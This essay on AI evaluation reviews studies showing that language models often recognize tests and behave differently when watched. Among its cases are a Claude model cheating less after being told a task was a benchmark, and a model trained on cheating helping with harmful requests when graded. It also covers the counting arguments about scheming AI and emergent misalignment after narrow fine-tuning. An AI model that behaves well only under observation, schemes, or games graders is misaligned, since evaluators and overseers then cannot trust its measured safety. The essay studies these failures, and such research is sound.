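Measurements show that recent models can often tell a test from real use. For its latest models, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examine the transcripts of an automated audit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a specific choice it made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

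In November 2026, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen) compared tests with real use directly. It studied six models as they carried out long tasks and came across warnings or restrictions. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The two rates therefore differed by at least 33.5 points for each model. A detector using only these mentions would be right about 67% of the time or more, so the total variation bound leaves room for a gap of at least 33.5 points between the failure rates in tests and in real use.

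Evaluators outside the big American companies have also found that models can recognize tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing Anthropic, describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model had remarked on the test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

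A model's output is an unreliable measure of whether it can recognize a test. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 remarked on tests less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic made a similar observation about Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring only a model's output will miss unstated awareness.

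The clearest record of a rise comes from a training run. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reported results from an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 at several points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI reported in a March 2026 follow-up that this part of the training contained no alignment tests and came before any safety training, so the rise did not come from practice on those tests.

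The follow-up also checked real use for a broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight outside the task. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations. These figures come from different models and can't be compared with each other, but both are far below the rates in tests.

An older study shows how large a gap the bound can allow. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half of them from tests, and asked nine models which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks with tools. This score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.95 is possible only if *V* is at least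 0.68, so the evaluators who wrote those tests could not have ruled out a gap of 68 points from the inputs alone.

### Noticing a test without acting on it

A model that recognizes a test may still do what it would have done anyway, just as a driver who spots a speed camera doesn't brake if she is already under the limit. Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave asks it to act the same whether or not it is being tested. Some evidence suggests that models often do this. Anthropic wrote that awareness of tests and reasoning about grading seemed to have only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are in a test. In one scenario from the o3 training run, misaligned actions were about as common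 at the end as at the start, although the model reasoned more and more about oversight.

But overall rates like these can hide a real effect. If a model recognizes 20% of the tests, and this lowers its rate of misbehavior in those tests by ten percentage points, the overall rate falls by only two points, which normal fluctuation during training could easily hide. A better method is to change the model's awareness of being tested and keep everything else the same. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behavior became more common when awareness was removed and less common when it was inserted.

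The effect can be large in a recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a programming task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With it, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. A second finding in the same post points the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of runs across peralice's own benchmark of such traps, against about 30% for the next most honest model, but it still exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

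*AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes a larger experiment on oversight in general by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy, and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, compliance with the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model. The rules were worded differently for each value, so some of the variation between values may come from the wording.

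### When tests make a model look worse

All these results fit the usual fear that models behave better when they notice a test. But all six models Hsu and Arnesen studied respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

Their explanation is that a model's guess about what the test measures matters more than whether it recognizes the test. Models succeeded in 46.1% of runs overall. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as an attack. These are correlations, but an experiment supports the explanation. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right objective raised their scores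 substantially and telling them a wrong one lowered them substantially. Infobae reports that the researchers acknowledge they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and had only six models.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar split for an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. This version was no worse than the normal model when ordinary users asked for something harmful, but it would help with such requests if the prompt said that its answer would be graded. For that model, a test with a visible grader would overstate the danger in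 ordinary use.

So an evaluator can't treat her score as an upper or lower limit on misbehavior without knowing how the model interprets her test. Comparisons between models seem more reliable. OpenAI says in its December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. This helps a developer choose between two versions, but she still can't tell how often the chosen version will fail. Anthropic's 43% doesn't establish a failure rate either, since, as cheema complains, the company reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

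### Removing the cues or the awareness

Discarding the tests that the model showed signs of recognizing would remove much of the evidence about the worst harms, because those tests are not a random selection. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that clear cases of stated awareness came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that openly suggested testing. The remaining tests would also include any that the model recognized without leaving a sign the evaluator could read. The smaller sample is a lesser problem. If a model passes 10,000 tests and shows signs of awareness in 43% of them, the other 5,700 passes still support an upper limit of 0.053% on its failure rate, compared with 0.03% for all 10,000.

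Making tests harder to recognize reduces *V*, the source of the problem. Building evaluations from real conversations helps, but OpenAI warns that simulated tool results can contain inconsistencies that reveal that a conversation is a replay. It also warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Evaluators therefore have to keep improving their tests just to keep *V* from rising.

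An evaluator can also try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. They could tell that the method had worked because they had created the difference themselves. But an evaluator doesn't know how a new model behaves when it takes the user to be real, so she has nothing to check the adjusted behavior against until people start using the model.

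## Does training favor simple functions?

An evaluator can't test a model under every condition it might react to. Many functions fit her results, so to judge how the model behaves in untested conditions, she needs to know which of those functions training was likely to produce. One common proposal is that training favors simple functions. A rule with a special exception takes longer to describe than the same rule without it, so a bias toward short descriptions would make the exception less likely. That bias would give her a reason to project one pattern rather than another, which is what Goodman was looking for.

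An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data equally well. A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias toward functions with a short description. Experiments on small networks have found a strong simplicity bias, and a theorem uses a function's short description to limit its error. But the limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the training data, which leaves out the inputs a tester worries about most.

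### Simplicity depends on the language

To measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a string *x*, we first have to fix a programming language *L*:

*K*_L(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : running *p* in *L* outputs *x* }.

A function that takes seven yes/no inputs and returns yes or no has 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so we can write it as a string of 128 answers in a fixed order. The function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints this string. No general procedure can find the shortest program, but the length of any program that prints the string is an upper limit on the complexity.

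The answer depends on *L*, though only up to a constant. Suppose *M* is another language, and we write an interpreter for *M* in *L* that is *c* bits long. The interpreter followed by the shortest *M* program for *x* is an *L* program that outputs *x*, so

*K*_L(*x*) ≤ *K*_M(*x*) + *c*.

The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter for *L* written in *M*. Neither constant depends on *x*, so the choice of language hardly matters for a very long string.

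The choice of language matters a great deal for Goodman's riddle. In a language with a built-in command for "green", a program for "grue" needs a date and a condition, which might take 50 extra bits, while in a language with built-in commands for "grue" and "bleen", the program for "green" needs them. An interpreter can easily be thousands of bits long, so the constant is large enough to allow either predicate to have the shorter program. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* gives an extreme case, in which anyone can define a new symbol Ξ so that a whole theory, however contrived, becomes the single short law Ξ = 0.

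Luigi Scorzato's paper excludes such tricks by adding a condition on measurement. If a theory treats a quantity as directly measurable, one measurement must give one connected range of values. Suppose we examine an emerald close to the critical time *t* with a slightly inaccurate clock. The result is one small region in terms of color and time but two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, so grue doesn't count as directly measurable. This is a real asymmetry, but it's unclear whether it helps with a language model, which receives a date in its prompt as exact text.

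### The network supplies its own language

A neural network's *architecture* is the arrangement of layers and connections that developers fix before training. It determines which function each setting of the weights computes, so we can think of the architecture as a programming language and the weights as a program. This means we don't have to choose the language ourselves.

Developers set a network's weights at random before training starts, so each function *f* has some probability *P*(*f*) of being the one the untrained network computes. If *P*(*f*) is 2⁻²⁰, then *f* in effect has a 20-bit description in this network's language. Whether a rule like "green" has a higher probability than a rule like "grue" depends on the network and how it receives its inputs, not on which words people grew up with.

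Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that the network's language should roughly agree with ordinary measures of simplicity. They applied a general bound,

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK̃*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K̃* is a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. The bound doesn't prove that a network has any bias. It implies that if some functions are far more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple.

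At the start of training, the architecture alone determines the language in which simplicity is measured, but training can change it. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks, unlike most older methods, learn their own measure of which inputs are similar. After a language model has been trained on a large part of the internet, the rules that further training can easily teach it probably depend on the concepts it learned there as well as on its architecture.

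### What random and trained networks compute

To measure *P*(*f*), Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from those inputs to that output, and the network can express almost all of them. In ten billion random settings of the weights, some functions appeared many times, and all the frequent ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, the same one almost certainly would not have appeared twice. A standard curve fitted the frequencies well. It implies that the most common function appears about once in 89 draws and that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolation.

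These networks were untrained. Developers train networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples, and this method could have a bias of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same small task and counted how often training arrived at each function. They compared these counts with estimates of how often random weights that fit the training data would compute each function. The counts and estimates agreed closely for several architectures and for tasks such as classifying handwritten digits and film reviews. Training therefore behaved roughly like drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as the batch size.

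Neither study could show that the simplicity bias *causes* good predictions, because neither could vary the bias much. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varied it using networks with tanh units, in which the bias weakens as the spread of the initial random weights increases. The study used ten-layer networks for the same seven-input functions and varied the spread from 1 to 8.

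They then chose a target function, trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training answers perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks (spread of 1) made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones (spread of 8). On very complex targets, both did badly. The strongly biased networks usually arrived at functions simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones at more complex functions.

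Even the weakly biased networks made their simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too small to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows like 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity, as Mingard and colleagues found for a spread of 1. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9*K*), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁸ = 256 times as probable as those of complexity 20. The learner then tends to find a complicated function that happens to fit the training data.

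In a further test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit above the target's complexity made the random learner steadily worse, but it hardly affected the strongly biased network, which rarely chose the more complex functions this allowed.

They also found that the measured bias, multiplied by how well functions of each complexity fit the data, closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training produced. This held for three targets and several training set sizes.

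The same pattern appeared when they trained larger networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 photographs of objects. Increasing the spread of the initial weights made predictions worse. They couldn't repeat the full calculation at this size, and these networks are far smaller than a language model. They expect that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the network's initial bias.

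Goldblum and colleagues found some direct evidence that language models favor simplicity. They defined a small language of arithmetic expressions that generate number sequences, which let them measure each sequence's complexity exactly. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with shorter expressions, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained models of the same type also favored simple sequences. These results concern the text that models produce and may not extend to the rules they follow in deciding what to refuse.

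### Does generalization need a special explanation?

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with a huge number of weights don't *overfit* (fit accidents of the training data and then predict badly). The question became famous in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues showed that the same type of network could predict well after training on correct image labels and could also learn randomly assigned labels perfectly. They concluded that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization, and repeated this in 2021.

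Wilson disagrees. He argues that the surprise comes from theories that judge a learner by how many functions it could represent, when they should consider which functions it favors among those that fit the data. Theories that allow for this have existed for decades.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with 150 powers of *x*, whose coefficients are penalized more heavily the higher the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line, because that fits the data with the smallest penalty. It can also fit pure noise perfectly. The polynomial therefore behaves like the neural networks of Zhang and colleagues, yet its behavior isn't considered mysterious. Wilson also reproduces their results for partly random labels with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method.

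He lists open questions, including why larger networks seem to be biased toward *more* compressible functions. His argument suggests that a compressible network will predict well, but it doesn't explain why training finds a compressible one.

One answer is that more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies the "dumbest possible" learner, which picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose a small network, *w* units wide and *d* layers deep, explains the data. A large network, *W* wide and *D* deep, can contain a copy of the small one in an enormous number of ways, since most of its other weights can take many values without affecting the output. These settings greatly outnumber those that fit the data but predict badly. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the chance of a wrong prediction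 on a new input is then at most *wdWD*/*n* after *n* examples. This bound grows in proportion to *W*, whereas the number of weights grows with *W*².

Others think the training method deserves more of the credit. The preprint version of the tanh study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), describes a large literature on this, including a proof that in simple linear models, gradient descent ends up at the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. It also cites a finding that training on small batches improves predictions by up to 5% compared with large ones. Wilson accepts that such effects help but denies that they are necessary. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which drawing weights at random until some fit the data gave competitive results. Mingard and colleagues are more cautious than Wilson and write that there is still no consensus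 on why such large networks work so well. The dispute is about why networks predict well on new inputs of a familiar kind.

### The Occam bound

Wilson's argument centers on a theorem often called an Occam bound, after William of Ockham's advice to prefer simpler explanations. By Hoeffding's inequality, if we choose a function before seeing *n* independent random samples and then test it on them, the chance that its true error exceeds its observed error by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²).

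Training chooses the function *after* seeing the samples, so we need limits that hold for all functions at once. We can get them by allowing each function *h* a different chance of breaking its limit, namely δ × 2^(−*K*(*h*)). If no program is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−*K*(*h*)) add up to at most 1. The chance that *any* function breaks its limit is then at most δ. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) equal to δ × 2⁻ᴷ and solving for *t* gives

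true error ≤ observed error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

with probability at least 1 − δ. This resembles the earlier bound for an evaluator's list of *M* rules, with *K* ln 2 in place of ln *M*. The difference is that the list can now be infinite, and simpler functions get tighter limits.

Take a function with *K* = 1,000,000 bits, *n* = 1,000,000,000 independent samples, and δ = 5%. Then *K* ln 2 is about 693,147 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the added term is

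√(693,150 / 2,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0186,

or about 1.9%. If the function makes errors on 3% of the samples, its true error is at most about 4.9%. Asking for much higher confidence would barely change this, because the complexity term is so much larger than the confidence term.

A million bits is very small for a language model. The model with eight billion weights from the discussion of the no-free-lunch theorems has a file of 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits. With a billion samples, the added term for the whole file would be 666%, which is too large to be informative. Bringing the term below 100% would require compressing the model to less than 1/44 of its size. Large compressions are possible because a trained network often contains much less information than its file size suggests. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used compression to prove, with 95% confidence, that an image classifier with millions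 of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on a standard task. Text is harder because neighboring words aren't independent samples, but researchers have adapted the bounds to allow for this.

An evaluator needs far fewer samples if she uses fresh tests. If the model passes 10,000 random tests that she drew after training, her upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. To get the added term in the Occam bound down to 0.03% for the million-bit function, she would need almost four trillion samples. If the function makes no errors on the billion samples, she can use a sharper version of the bound, (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*n*, but it still gives 0.07%. The advantage of the Occam bound is that the training data can serve as the samples.

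### The guarantee covers only the training distribution

The "true error" in the bound is an average over the distribution the samples came from. Inputs that never occur under that distribution don't count toward the average, so the guarantee holds however the function behaves on them.

Suppose *f* is the million-bit function, and *g* gives the same answers as *f* except on inputs with some feature that is absent from the training distribution, where it gives the opposite answer. Describing the feature and the switch might take 300 bits. Both functions have the same observed error and the same true error. The added term is 1.8617% for *f* and 1.8619% for *g*. The bound is correct and practically identical for both, although they disagree on every input with that feature.

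A better measure of simplicity wouldn't help. The bound holds for any language chosen before seeing the data, and a poor choice only loosens it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could calculate as valid a bound for her favorite hypothesis as we could for ours. Both bounds apply to emeralds drawn from the same distribution as the examined ones, which includes none first examined after *t*.

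The density-ratio bound can extend the guarantee to a different distribution, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If some inputs are 54 times as likely in use as in training, the 1.9% bound rises to more than 100%. The error must also be the one the evaluator cares about. Most of a language model's training measures error at predicting the next word of a web page. A low error on that task puts no limit on how often the model helps with a harmful request.

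### Do simple functions extrapolate well?

A weaker claim may still be true: a simple function that fits the training data will usually behave sensibly on different inputs. Wilson's polynomial illustrates why this is appealing. If the data lie on a line between 0 and 10, the penalized polynomial continues the line beyond 10, whereas an unpenalized one could fit the same points and swing wildly just past the last one. But continuing the line is correct only if the straight-line rule also holds beyond 10. That is a further inductive assumption, and a good fit between 0 and 10 does not support it over a rule that bends at 11.

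Some extrapolations of this type do succeed. Wilson describes a network that estimated the angle at which a face was turned. It accurately recognized a turn of 60 degrees after training only on quite different angles, because it had learned to treat faces at similar angles as similar. This simple rule was right everywhere because the same geometry governs all angles.

Simplicity bias would supply the starting odds that tests can't. Suppose a rule's probability before training is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, and a rule with a particular exception takes 20 more bits to describe than the plain rule. Then the plain rule is about a million (2²⁰) times as probable as the one with the exception. If the training data don't bear on the exception, those odds stay the same after training.

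But there may be about a million different exceptions that take 20 bits to describe, so the rules that contain one of them could together be about as probable as the plain rule. Mingard and colleagues found the same cancellation in their strongly biased networks, where every level of complexity was about equally likely. The training data then rule out the exceptions that would have shown up in them, but not those that affect only other inputs. So a bias this strong is a good reason to doubt any exception we name in advance, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there is one at all.

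D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same architecture and therefore the same initial bias. The classifiers scored almost identically on ordinary photographs but differed much more on pixelated ones, so the bias had not led them all to generalize in the same way.

A strong simplicity bias can also make a network miss exceptions that are part of the intended rule. In the experiments with seven inputs, the strongly biased networks typically learned a function simpler than the target, even though they answered all 64 training inputs correctly. If a developer's intended rule includes an exception that rarely or never appears in the training data, the network will probably not learn it.

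## Is safe behavior everywhere the simplest function that passes the tests?

If training favors short rules, a model that refused harmful requests throughout its training and in every test has probably learned "refuse harmful requests", and so should refuse in real use too. The rival rule, "refuse harmful requests if this is a test, and otherwise comply", has an extra clause that training never rewarded.

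This is a good argument against rules made by adding a clause to the safe rule. But some rules that fit the same tests have no extra clause. Experiments on language models also show that training can produce a much broader rule than developers had in mind, or attach a condition nobody intended.

### Why training should rarely add an exception

A model that behaves safely only "if this is a test" has to detect tests, and training penalizes it for failing to. Suppose it mistakes one training example in 1,000 for real use. Over a million examples, it then misbehaves a thousand times during grading, and each time training adjusts its weights to make that behavior less likely. A model that behaves safely everywhere avoids these corrections.

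*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) adds that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A model that becomes dangerous in response to a subtle cue would go against that bias.

Neither point is decisive. Training doesn't penalize the clause in a model that never mistakes training for real use, and recent models are good at recognizing tests. If a model does make that mistake, training might correct it by improving the detector and leaving the clause in place. Developers also already train models to react to small changes in the input. For example, a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person can differ by a single word.

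### Rules that contain no exception

Suppose that a model has given honest answers in every test. It might have learned any of these rules:

- Be honest.
- Say what graders like.
- Act well when somebody is watching.

All three produce honest answers as long as the graders are watching, know the truth and reward it. They give different answers when a user would like to hear something false, or when nobody will check. None of them is just another with a clause added, so we can't tell which is shortest by counting clauses. Which is shortest depends on the concepts the network already has, and its training text contained a great deal about flattery and about people who behave only under supervision.

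The training data can also favor the wrong rule. Suppose graders compare 100,000 pairs of answers and prefer a pleasing falsehood to the truth in 1% of them. "Be honest" predicts 1,000 of these choices wrongly, while "say what graders like" predicts them all correctly. Even if each wrong prediction only halves a rule's probability, the probability of "be honest" falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and it would have to be 1,000 bits shorter than "say what graders like" to make up for that.

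In *shortcut learning*, a network learns an easier rule than the intended one because both work on the training data. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post noted that this was easy to fix. When the coin's position was random in only a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. Some contrived rule could also have fitted the altered episodes, but the agent learned the intended one once the data ruled out the shortcut.

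That remedy isn't available for every rule. A developer can move a coin, but he can't train a model on unwatched examples, because he has to look at an answer to grade it.

Belrose and Pope consider this type of ambiguity less serious than it sounds. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same meals where such dots are usually flies, so natural selection can't distinguish them. They answer that selection and training only have to produce the right behavior in situations the system is likely to meet. This answer is fair for a frog that stays in its pond, but an evaluator is asking about a model whose situations will change.

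### The counting argument for scheming

A model might also act well when watched because it plans to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training for this reason, and he examines an argument that training will probably produce such models.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins or getting rewarded. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness, because doing well in training now may help it pursue that goal later. There are therefore many more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and training will probably produce a schemer.

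Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it treats training as a random draw from all the models that score well. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the number of candidates, then 100 extra steps would cancel the schemers' advantage. A large training run has far more steps than that.

He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. The possibility therefore deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids it. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that standard training on varied, long tasks would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, somewhat better than humans and aware of its situation.

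Belrose and Pope reply to the counting argument with a parallel one whose conclusion is false. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. One experiment trained a network on 992 of these pairs. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and practically none of those get even half of the other pairs right. By the same reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, yet networks trained this way do generalize.

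Networks could also have learned the bad functions. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

Arvan's argument from the number of misaligned functions made the same mistake of turning a count into a probability. Belrose and Pope trace this mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which tells us to give all outcomes equal probability if we have no reason to favor any. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. A 2026 post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints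 at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of outcomes, so the question has no answer until we know how the chord is drawn.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of schemers arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

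### Carlsmith's answer

In his answer to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob eats. Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, Carlsmith thinks we should give a high probability to Chinese. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Counting would have given us the wrong answer about golf, but that is little reason to ignore it for restaurants. Similarly, counting wrongly predicts that networks won't generalize, but that doesn't show it fails for scheming.

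He agrees that if whatever makes networks generalize also works against schemers, that would be evidence against scheming. But he thinks Belrose and Pope haven't identified what it is. It can't simply be that training favors models that do the same thing on new data as on old, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. The obvious candidate is a bias toward simplicity, and the disagreement is partly about whether this bias favors schemers.

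This seems right, but it leaves the 25% with little support. The restaurant count is useful because we know roughly how people choose restaurants, and we know that the number nearby matters. We don't know that the number of possible goals affects training in a similar way.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's post, among them Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, accept that the argument about addition fails, but they think it fails because it counts functions. They would instead count programs or settings of a network's weights, many of which can compute the same function.

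Imagine a network's weights are a program *N* bits long. If a function needs only *K* of those bits, the other *N* − *K* can be anything, so 2^(*N*−*K*) programs compute it, which is 2⁻ᴷ of all programs. Suppose addition takes 1,000 bits. Memorizing the 992 training sums takes about 14,000, since each sum contains about 14 bits. All the memorizing programs together, whatever they do on other problems, then make up about 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ of all programs, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for addition. So treating all programs as equally likely correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

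Byrnes argues that on this view the counting argument and the simplicity argument for scheming are the same. If a program consists of a planner followed by a goal, specifying an acceptable goal might take *G* bits. A schemer doesn't need any particular goal, so those bits can be anything, which makes schemers 2ᴳ times as numerous. But a schemer has to work out that it should play along, and keep checking whether it is safe to stop. If that takes *S* extra bits, the odds of a schemer are 2^(*G*−*S*) to 1.

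Carlsmith thinks that *G* is tiny. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one bit per weight, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. This is reassuring if simplicity matters only because a simple goal frees up weights for other work. But if training produced programs with probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, a 50-bit advantage would make schemers about 10¹⁵ times as likely, before accounting for *S*.

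Neither side measures *S*. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than its simpler goal helps, mainly because the reasoning could lower its score in training. Byrnes answers that a very capable model can already plan and deceive, so we shouldn't count those abilities against a schemer again. Belrose and Pope doubt that models have a separate goal. They think a model learns many context-dependent habits, which people may or may not find useful to describe as a goal. If they are right, the formula doesn't apply.

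Carlsmith also notes that if training selected only for the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, though hydrogen never mattered in its training. He finds this implausible. What a network learned earlier probably affects which goals it can easily adopt, and fine-tuning experiments give some evidence of this.

### Narrow training that changed everything

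*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

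In a control experiment, models were trained on the same flawed code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the assistant a reason to write flawed code without bad intentions. So the network generalized from something more like the character of an assistant who would write the code than from the code alone.

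Experts surveyed before this result was published found it highly surprising, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect also appears in several families of open models, and that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests. A test consisting only of such requests could therefore miss the effect.

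Turner and Soligo (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated why models learn the broad rule. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, and it then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To get a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions, they added a penalty for any change in the model's output probabilities on other topics. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

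So the network could represent the narrow rule, but training didn't choose it without the penalty. Turner and Soligo compared the two solutions in several ways:

- The broad solution fit the bad medical advice better, although that advice was all the data either solution had to match.
- It did so with a smaller change to the model's weights.
- Its fit deteriorated more slowly when they added random noise to that change.
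- When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it reverted to the broad solution.

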